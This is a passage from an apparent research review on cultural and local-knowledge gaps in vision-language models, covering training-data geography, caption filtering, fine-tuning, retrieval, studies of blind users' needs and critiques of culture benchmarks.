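*Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could estimate when individual buildings were built. Its dataset, YearGuessr, has photographs of 55,546 buildings in 157 countries, taken from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons. An estimate counted as correct if it was within five years. The researchers measured fame by a year of Wikipedia page views.

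| Model | Correct, under 100 views (%) | Correct, over 100,000 views (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 58.4 | +34.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 19.0 | 48.7 | +29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.9 | 34.2 | +17.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4 | 41.6 | +17.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.6 | 12.7 | −3.9 |
| Swin-B | 15.9 | 9.1 | −6.8 |

The last two are image classifiers that the researchers trained on the dataset's own buildings and dates. They can use only a building's appearance, and they did slightly worse on the famous ones, possibly because many landmarks combine several styles or have been renovated. Famous buildings are therefore not easier to date by eye, so the vision-language models probably did better on them by recognising the buildings and using dates memorised in training.

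Based on the percentages, only 113 of the 11,087 test buildings are in the most-viewed group, so the margin of error is about 9 points. The gaps in the first four rows are much larger than that.

About 63% of the buildings in YearGuessr are in the Americas, so the result suggests that obscurity lowers scores even on subjects from well-documented countries. The German study left open whether models fail to recognize German celebrities because they are German or because they are little known. The YearGuessr result is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it, because Szu-Tu and colleagues did not compare equally obscure buildings from different countries. Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by an average of 24 years in the Americas and 58 in Europe, but the difference is hard to interpret because Europe has more old buildings, and every model made larger errors on those.

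Page views are also only a stand-in for the number of training pictures, which the study did not count. A church that everyone in one small country knows can have as many views as one that a few people in many countries have looked up.

### Where the training pictures come from

Two studies from 2026 estimated which countries the pictures in open training collections show. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) searched for captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house, a beach or a flag. A language model picked out the place names and assigned each caption to a country using a geographical database. A classifier then removed pictures that did not show the thing named in the caption.

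In three collections with English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures the method could match to a country. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The correlation between a country's number of pictures and the size of its economy was 0.82.

The share of each country or region varied considerably with the language of the captions. South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions, and Japan came first among Japanese ones. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a similar shift in a collection drawn from Wikipedia. The United States accounted for 20.0% of the countries named in English text, but 8.5% in a sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese text. The ten largest economies still made up 53.5% of the countries named in that sample.

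Both studies work from captions, but most captions do not name a place, so the country shown in most of the pictures is unknown. In the English collections that Basu and colleagues examined, 55% to 58% of captions gave no location, as did over 80% of captions for pictures of living rooms.

The two studies also disagree about one collection, CC12M. Basu and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom appeared most often. Nayeem and Rafiei, who matched the text against a list of countries, nationalities and cities, put Iceland first with 10.2% and the United States second with 10.0%. The difference may come from the samples, since Basu's team looked only at captions that mention the 20 things it studied, or from errors in the matching. When Basu's team tried simple word matching on captions naming towns around the world, only 24% of the countries assigned were correct.

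A country's total number of pictures is a poor guide to whether a model will recognize its celebrities. Norway appears more often than Mexico in one of the collections, but its pictures vary less and mostly show mountains, views and bridges. Germany has one of the world's largest economies, so its total should be fairly high, yet the models in the German study named only 6% of its celebrities on average. Neither of the 2026 studies counted pictures of particular people or landmarks.

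### What filters remove

Developers commonly discard pictures without English captions before training. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice with SigLIP, which matches pictures to texts in the same way as BioCLIP2. Many vision-language models use a model of this kind as their image encoder.

Researchers trained SigLIP on three versions of a Google web collection: only the pictures with English captions, pictures with captions in any language, and those same multilingual pictures with all captions translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, and trained three models on each version to check that the differences were not due to chance.

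| Test | English captions only (%) | Worldwide, original captions (%) | Worldwide, translated captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only model misidentified Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, while the worldwide model identified it correctly. But the English-only model scored higher on ImageNet and COCO, the two standard tests. A developer who checked only those scores would conclude that filtering for English improved the model.

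Translating the captions raised the landmark score by another 3 points, at least partly because the test used English landmark names. The translated captions might help less if users asked in Persian, which the study did not test.

Even the best of the three models got about half of the landmarks wrong, so removing the language filter recovers only a small part of what is missing. Besides names, the filter kept the English-only image encoder from learning some of the visual details that distinguish one country from another. To test the image encoders alone, a simple classifier was fitted to guess the country of a photograph from at most 25 labelled examples per country. On one collection of everyday objects, its accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only encoder and 36.5% with the one trained on translated worldwide captions.

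Pouget and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss on standard tests by training a model on the translated worldwide data for five sixths of the time and on English captions for the rest. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, 2 points higher. This was much less than the landmark gain from training only on the translated worldwide data.

Another kind of filter removes names from captions. Udandarao and colleagues point out that the captions in CC-3M, a collection of about 3 million pictures, contain no proper names. A model can learn from CC-3M what a singer looks like, but not who a particular singer is.

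### Korean captions without Korean pictures

Training a model in a country's language does not necessarily teach it to recognise things from that country. Ju and colleagues built VARCO-VISION-14B for Korean and English. In Kim and Jung's *KOFFVQA* results, it scored 85 out of 100 on reading Korean text in pictures, 45 on recognising internationally known subjects and 10 on recognising subjects known to Koreans in particular.

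Several models not advertised as supporting Korean did better on the Korean subjects than VARCO-VISION, which scored 10. Ovis2-8B scored 30 and Llama 3.2 90B scored 40. Each recognition score probably rests on only ten questions, so VARCO-VISION may have answered just one correctly, and the 35-point gap between its two recognition scores is about as large as the margin of error. Its score on Korean text makes it unlikely that the model simply could not handle the language.

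A possible reason is the source of the Korean captions. *Large-scale Bilingual Language-Image Contrastive Learning* (2022), which introduced a Korean-English model called KELIP, observes that many multilingual training sets consist of machine-translated captions, which are weak on proper nouns and cultural information. An English caption about Big Ben is still about Big Ben after it is translated into Korean. The worldwide captions in the Google study were also translated, but they came with pictures from many countries. VARCO-VISION's scores do not show whether its Korean captions mostly describe international pictures.

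KELIP's training data instead includes 708 million pictures with Korean text, mainly from Korean websites. It includes 50 million photographs of celebrities with their names, to teach the model to recognise faces. This is the most direct remedy for the celebrity gap, but KELIP matches pictures to text and does not write answers, so it cannot be tested on benchmarks such as *KOFFVQA*.

### Further training on local subjects

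A developer with an existing model can also train it further on local pictures, which is much cheaper than starting again. The main risk is that the model loses some of its general abilities. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues tried this for 42 countries at once in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025), and Hsieh and colleagues tried it for Taiwan alone. The table gives scores before and after this training. CVQA, MERLIN and TaiwanVQA are the tests of local subjects.

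| Study | Model | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Pangea-7B | CVQA, local subjects | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| | | MERLIN, naming particular things | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| | | M3Exam, general (exam questions) | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| | | MaXM, general (questions about pictures) | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Llama 3.2 11B | TaiwanVQA, recognition | 45.6 | 61.0 |
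| | | TaiwanVQA, reasoning | 19.1 | 36.4 |
| | | MMMU, general (academic subjects) | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| | Phi-3.5 Vision | TaiwanVQA, recognition | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| | | TaiwanVQA, reasoning | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| | | MMMU, general (academic subjects) | 43.2 | 43.1 |

#### CulturalPangea: 22 million questions from a knowledge base

Nyandwi's team selected entries from Wikidata, an open database of facts about people, places and things, that were linked to one of the 42 countries, for example by a birthplace or a heritage listing. They downloaded one to three pictures for each entry and used templates in 39 languages to turn the facts into questions and answers. For example, a picture of a person might come with "Where was this person born?" Every subject also had a question asking what the picture shows. A language model then rewrote the text to sound natural and was instructed not to reveal the subject's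 name in the question. The team also used vision-language models to discard pictures that did not fit.

The result was 22 million questions and answers. The researchers trained an existing open model, Pangea-7B, on 13 million of them and on 5 million multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. To preserve its other skills, they mixed in 5.8 million examples from its earlier general training. Training the new model, CulturalPangea, took 720 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

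The model's scores on the two general tests fell by 2% to 3% early in training, then recovered and ended higher than they started.

The 15-point gain on MERLIN is the largest in the study, and the researchers achieved it without changing the image encoder. The encoder must already have captured enough detail to tell many of these subjects apart, and the training taught the rest of the model which names go with them. Some of the gain may come from the 90,000 examples the team added from another collection to improve the naming of particular things, rather than from the Wikidata questions.

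Training on local subjects raised CulturalPangea's score on *CVQA* by only 2 points. Llama 3.2 11B, which had no such training, scored 69.6%, more than 10 points higher. On this test, where many questions can be answered without naming what is pictured, the training did not make up for starting with a weaker model.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with new knowledge. On ALM-Bench, a test of cultural questions in many languages, CulturalPangea gained 3.3 points on average in 17 languages that its new questions did not cover. The model may have transferred facts between languages, as the researchers think, or it may have become better at answering this type of question. Gains also varied by topic, with accuracy rising from 64.4% to 71.8% on heritage but hardly changing on festivals.

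The method can only teach a model about subjects that have a Wikidata entry and a free photograph, and richer countries have more of both. Japan, for example, has many entries and pictures in the training set. A Mindanao heritage site that the Philippine benchmark left out because it had no public photograph would be missing from this training set for the same reason.

#### Fine-tuning on Taiwanese pictures

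Hsieh and colleagues worked on a far smaller scale, with 1,736 photographs left over from building *TaiwanVQA*. They turned the two questions for each photograph into short dialogues. Qwen2-VL then described each photograph, and GPT-4o wrote three more dialogues from each description, for a total of 8,680.

Llama's recognition score rose from 45.6% to 51.6% with only the human-written material, and to 61.0% with the full set, which included the extra dialogues. Phi-3.5 Vision gained less than 3 points from the same data, about the margin of error for 1,000 questions.

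Llama's 5-point gain on MMMU, which has nothing to do with Taiwan, suggests that the training improved the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions as well as its knowledge of Taiwanese food. Llama's scores without answer options support this. Before the extra training, it answered 24.2% of the *TaiwanVQA* reasoning questions correctly in its own words, but only 19.1% when it had to pick the right letter in all four orders of the options. The multiple-choice score therefore left out some questions that the model could already answer. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when PaliGemma 2 improved by 40 points after training on questions about other facts.

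Giving the fine-tuned models the open questions too could have separated new knowledge from better test-taking, but the paper reports open answers only for the original models. The training set shares no pictures or questions with the test, but the same dish or festival could appear in both, so the gains may not extend to Taiwanese subjects missing from the training set.

### Looking the subject up

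A developer can also let a model look facts up, as Libovický and colleagues did for questions without pictures. *VLR-Bench* (Lim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tests how much supplied text helps with picture questions. Half of its 300 questions are on general knowledge and half on cultural subjects from English-, Chinese- and Korean-speaking settings. Each comes with five short passages, of which two contain the information needed, two are on a related topic and one is irrelevant.

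An answer counted as correct if it contained both of two keywords that an annotator had chosen.

| Model and language | Without passages (%) | With passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 61.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 36.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 31.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, Chinese | 10.8 | 75.6 |
| X-LLaVA, Korean | 6.0 | 59.6 |

GPT-4o scored 30 points lower in Korean than in English, and the passages removed almost all of that gap. They supplied both the facts and the Korean words for them, which would help a model that recognises a subject but doesn't know its local name. However, the keyword score overstates how well some models did. LLaVA-1.5 reached 88.4% in English, above GPT-4o, because it often copied the passages into its answers. Lim and colleagues also did not report separate scores for the cultural questions.

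These figures are close to the best that text lookup could achieve, because the researchers supplied the right passages. A real system has to find the passages itself, which is hard when the question does not name the subject.

Image retrieval would address this step. A system would convert the user's photograph into numbers, compare it with a store of labelled photographs and pass the closest label to the model. A developer could add a Slovak presenter with only a few labelled photographs and no new training. But she has to be in the store, and a list like OVEN's might not include her. Lim and colleagues call image search crucial and list its absence as a limitation of their study.

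Supplying text or labels at answer time does not change the model, so its scores on general tests stay the same when the lookup is off. Training a model to make better use of passages can lower its scores without them. After Lim's team trained X-LLaVA on English and Korean examples with passages, its Korean score with passages rose from 59.6% to 62.4%, but its score without them fell from 6.0% to 0.8%.

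## Whether the tests match what local people know and ask

Teaching a model to recognise more German singers will raise its score on a test of German singers, but it may not help people in Germany, most of whom can identify a famous singer themselves. The questions people actually ask about pictures are a better guide to what they need from a model.

### Questions that Koreans posted online

*What Users Leave Unsaid* draws on 86,052 questions with pictures from nine Korean websites, including the general question-and-answer site Naver KnowledgeIn and forums for gamers, programmers and biologists. The researchers kept 653. They removed political and offensive material, questions of taste, and questions that depend on the date, such as whether a shop is open now. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o and two other models of its time already answered well, and questions where the picture made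 little difference. Seven native speakers then checked the remaining questions.

Many of the questions are vague, such as "How do I remove this?" with a photo of a ceiling fitting. The largest categories are natural objects such as animals and plants (92 questions) and gaming (91). The entertainment and arts category, where celebrity portraits would belong, has 50.

Because a useful reply often has several parts, the researchers graded answers by checklist. A language model turned each human answer from the website into a checklist of one to five points. For example, one person asked where to buy a strip of skirting board like the one a dog had torn off. A good reply had to give the correct Korean term for the strip and suggest searching for it online. GPT-5 Mini scored each point 1, 0.5 or 0, and the question's score was the average.

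Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.5% and GPT-5 48.0%. The best open-weight model, Skywork-R1V3, scored 27.8%, and VARCO-VISION 2.0, a model built for Korean, scored 15.6%. These scores are low partly because the researchers removed the easier questions.

According to the researchers, 23.7% of the questions, or about 155, need specifically Korean knowledge. These include questions about Seoul metro signs, a Naver service for local businesses, an old family register and the actors in a drama scene. The published scores are broken down by topic, not by whether a question needs Korean knowledge, so they do not show how much harder these questions were.

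The researchers rewrote every question to include what the asker had left out, which raised GPT-5's score to 57.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorted the errors of six models by cause. It attributed 12.7% of 3,164 errors on the original questions to missing Korean knowledge, and 19.0% of 2,834 errors on the rewritten ones. The number of such errors rose from about 400 to about 540, although the rewriting had not made any question more Korean. The vague wording of the original questions had probably hidden some of the gaps in knowledge. In a smaller test with 100 English questions from the Stack Exchange forums, missing cultural knowledge explained only 2.7% of the errors.

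Some failures involved things that a test of celebrities and landmarks would not include. Models identified orange bags beside a country road as safety markers or wasp traps, but the bags were sandbags for icy weather. Models also mistook a Korean phone for a Sony or a Nokia.

The 23.7% covers only the hard questions that passed the filters, so it is not the share of all Korean questions that need local knowledge. People who post on a public forum may also ask different things from people who send a photograph directly to a chatbot.

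### Questions from blind people

Blind people often need help identifying a coin or a snack from their own country, though sighted people rarely do. VizWiz is a collection of photographs that blind people took because they wanted to know something about them. For *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024), Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues asked 165 people to search VizWiz for pictures related to their own cultural background. They kept the 324 pictures on which at least two people agreed, covering 60 cultures. More than 96% of the participants suggested a caption with more cultural detail than the existing ones.

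Human raters judged over 90% of the captions by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to be accurate, but preferred captions written by people who knew the culture. The models could often name packaged food and drink, such as Japanese mochi and Korean kimchi, and could read the labels in many scripts. They confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes and did not recognise the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen.

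A caption can also be accurate but not useful. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, inspected 100 captions of these pictures from each of two open-weight models. About a third were correct but generic. One described an elegant coin with a bird in flight, while the human caption identified a 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane, including the value a blind person needs to know to pay with it.

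The same team translated 500 questions from blind users into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 61.9% in English to 44.9% on the translated questions, and PaliGemma's fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. Models often replied in English, which would be of little use to someone who does not speak it.

Interviews show how such failures affect blind people, though not how common they are. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people in autumn 2023. One lived next to a Mexican grocery and could not get the app Seeing AI to identify the products there. Another had a shirt showing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, and the app described the dancer as an animal. Apps have improved since then, but local support is still uneven. According to *VisionAId* (2026), a study of a Romanian assistant for blind people, Seeing AI does not support the Romanian language or currency.

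Of the categories in the German study, supermarket products come closest to these needs. Models did well on them, but the study used clean pictures from online shops. Blind people's photographs are often blurry or have the label cut off, so a model that did well in the study could still fail on many of them.

### Who decides that a subject is locally known

Benchmark builders need a way to decide which subjects people in a country know. Most rely on their own judgement or on a list compiled for another purpose.

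Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked residents instead, though about customs rather than pictures. They put 611 questions about everyday life in India, such as the usual gift for new parents, to 25 people, five from each of five regions. An answer counted as common knowledge in a region if at least four of its five people gave it. For 96 questions, no region reached that agreement, so even questions that seem to have an obvious local answer may not have one.

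| Test | Who or what decided | What the rule leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| German comparison by Peinl and Tischler | The researchers | Whether most Germans know the subject |
| CUS-QA | Student writers, who judged whether at least 10,000 people knew the fact | Whether more than a small minority know it |
| Tanawpamana | The Philippine heritage registry | Whether official status means that people recognise the site |
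| *ChinaHeritaQA* | The UNESCO list | Whether the site is less known abroad |
| Cultural pictures from VizWiz | Two people with the same background | Whether others from that background would agree |
| Madhusudan and colleagues | Four out of five residents of a region | Whether five people represent the region |

A panel of five gives only a rough measure of agreement in a region. If 80% of the region's people would give the same answer, at least four of the five will do so about 74% of the time, so the rule rejects about a quarter of such questions. If only half would give that answer, the rule still accepts the question about 19% of the time. Larger panels would reduce both errors.

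Researchers could select pictures the same way, by showing each one to residents without answer options and keeping the subjects that most of them can name. Collecting 100 answers for each of the 153 German celebrity portraits would take 510 people if each person saw 30 portraits. At ten seconds a portrait, they would spend about 43 hours in total, less than half the time that the graders of *CUS-QA* spent on the models' answers.

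Such a survey would also supply a human baseline for each picture, which would show which of a model's errors matter. An average shows only how hard the test is for residents. A model that fails on portraits that 90% of Germans can name has a different problem from one that fails only on portraits that 20% can name. Surveying a second group from abroad would show whether the subjects are country-specific.

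Few visual tests have any human baseline. *K-Viscuit* and *ChinaHeritaQA* have small ones, but the German, Philippine and Taiwanese tests and *CUS-QA* have none.

### Whether lower fame excuses a lower score

One can object that a gap between local and international subjects is not evidence of bias, because local subjects are less famous. They have fewer captioned pictures, so a model would do worse on them even if its training treated every country alike.

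In one collection of buildings, most of them in the Americas, vision-language models dated famous buildings much more accurately than obscure ones. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, showed nine models 77 photographs of fire festivals and real fires. Every model named Burning Man, an American festival, in at least 60% of the photographs of Burning Man. The paper lists all nine at 0% for Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, but it also prints an example in which GPT-4o names the festival.

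Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern to Western bias in the training data, but how famous each festival is explains their figures at least as well. No model scored above 10% on Samhuinn, a Scottish festival, while the best score on Inti Raymi, a Peruvian one, was 43%. The comparison is rough because there were only a handful of pictures for each festival.

The reply to the fame objection is that worldwide fame is the wrong measure for residents. Suppose 4 million people know a certain singer, 80% of her country's population, and 160 million people know a certain actor, 2% of the world's population. We would expect far more captioned pictures of the actor. But someone who photographs a concert poster in the singer's country is more likely to need her name than his. A model that can't identify her serves that person badly, whatever the reason for the failure.

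The two sides disagree partly because they use "bias" differently. It can mean that a model does worse on one country's subjects than on equally obscure subjects from another, which the German study did not test. It can also mean that a model is less useful in some countries than in others. A gap on subjects that residents ask about is evidence of this second kind of bias, even if fame fully explains the gap.

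Developers also partly control the supply of training pictures, which the fame objection assumes is fixed. In the Google experiment, keeping only the pictures with English captions lowered the score on landmarks around the world, although the landmarks were just as famous.

The gap matters more to residents for some subjects than for others. Sighted residents already know their country's most famous faces, so they have little reason to ask about them, though they may still want a model to caption or search photographs. A blind person may want to know who is in a photograph. Judging by the Korean forum questions and the VizWiz photographs, banknotes, road objects and services seem to matter more often, but tests that ask for names mostly cover people, buildings and food.

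### Pictures that models may have trained on

Benchmark builders often use pictures from Wikipedia or Wikimedia Commons because they come with names and free licences. Model developers collect them as training data for the same reasons. A model may therefore identify the subject of a test photograph it was trained on without being able to recognise that subject in other photographs.

Models may have seen some of the test pictures in training, which can distort the measured gap between local and international pictures in either direction. The gap will look too small if only the local pictures come from Wikipedia, and too large if only the international ones come from a well-known research collection. Peinl and Tischler checked for this effect with public celebrity pictures and found no consistent advantage for pictures that models were likely to have seen.

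New pictures reduce the problem but create others. Zhang and colleagues found their Weibo photographs by searching for the names of the sites, so many of the posts probably contain the answer, and a developer could have trained a model on those posts too. Tan and colleagues generated pictures that no model had seen, but the generator may have added clues to the country. Yu and colleagues kept their test pictures private so that developers could not train later models on them, but the pictures came from public websites, and the team published the addresses.

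Museum objects pose the same difficulty. *Pothen* (2026) tests whether models can tell where 750 objects from two museums come from. It also checks how well models do with only the museum's name and the object's title, but acknowledges that this does not show whether a model works out the origin from the object's appearance or remembers a widely reproduced piece. A more direct check would be to photograph the same subjects again. A large drop in scores on the new pictures would suggest that the model had memorised the old ones.

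### Celebrities and products that date

Heritage sites change slowly, but a list of celebrities or supermarket products can be out of date within a few years. A model cannot name a singer who became famous after its training data was collected, and a product may get new packaging. Older Czechs may know a 1960s protest singer whom many teenagers could not name, so a human baseline depends on the age of the people surveyed and needs renewing as the population changes.

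Culture changes while the material used to study it stays fixed, but few researchers seem to treat this as a serious problem. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) read the stated limitations of 57 papers on language models and culture and found this one in only 12% of them.

The Korean researchers removed questions that depend on the date. This keeps their checklists valid for longer, but it is not a good solution because it excludes everyday questions such as when the last train leaves. A benchmark could instead replace some of its celebrities and products every year and keep the rest, so that researchers can still compare older and newer models on the same pictures.

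### A country as a stand-in for a culture

These tests group subjects by country, which critics consider too coarse. Research on language models often does the same. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of that field, reports that 72.8% of the papers it covers use language to represent culture and 22.2% use a country or region. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman found that 36% of the 57 papers they reviewed used nationality. They object that borders are political and that people within them differ.

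In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of 20 text benchmarks. They would keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local communities and people who have moved abroad. Their review excludes visual benchmarks because they think pictures need a separate analysis.

The Indian survey shows how much customs can vary within a country. Respondents within each of the five regions agreed on an answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of them (39.4%). The comparison was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Agreement across all regions was most common for traffic and transport (22.6% of questions on that topic), perhaps because traffic rules are largely national, and least common for festivals (1.8%).

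This suggests that a person's country predicts some kinds of knowledge better than others. People across a country often watch the same television channels and use the same banknotes, so the criticism applies less to a test of national politicians or coins than to a test of wedding food. Still, a test of American subjects would not have helped the blind customer of the Mexican grocery.

Benchmark builders have replied to the criticism in several ways. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests image generators, defends the use of countries on the ground that their residents share substantial knowledge and norms. *Pothen* describes region as a practical category for sampling, not an equivalent of culture. For *IndicVisionBench* (2025), cultural experts sought about 100 pictures from each Indian state and territory, which captures more of the variation within India but requires many more pictures.

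Another criticism is that the tests' questions are too shallow. In *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) review 35 papers on pictures and culture and call naming things the coarsest layer of culture. They point out that *CVQA* asks for the name of a Philippine rice cake and when people sell it, but not who usually makes it or whether it has a religious meaning.

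*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" evaluation, terms that come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a thin description of a wink records that an eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant. Qadri and colleagues discussed AI-generated pictures with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who drew on their own experience to judge pictures of their own cultures by many standards besides accuracy.

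Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluations to supplement thin ones. Naming tests are thin, but a model that cannot recognize Karel Kryl in a photograph is unlikely to explain from it what his songs meant to Czechs. A model that names him correctly may still be unable to explain this.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman propose localisation as a more modest aim than cultural competence. Developers would first decide what an application is for and who will use it, then test whether it has the local knowledge it needs. For an app that helps blind shoppers in Romania, the test would use photographs taken by blind people of Romanian banknotes and products in local shops, with questions and answers in Romanian.
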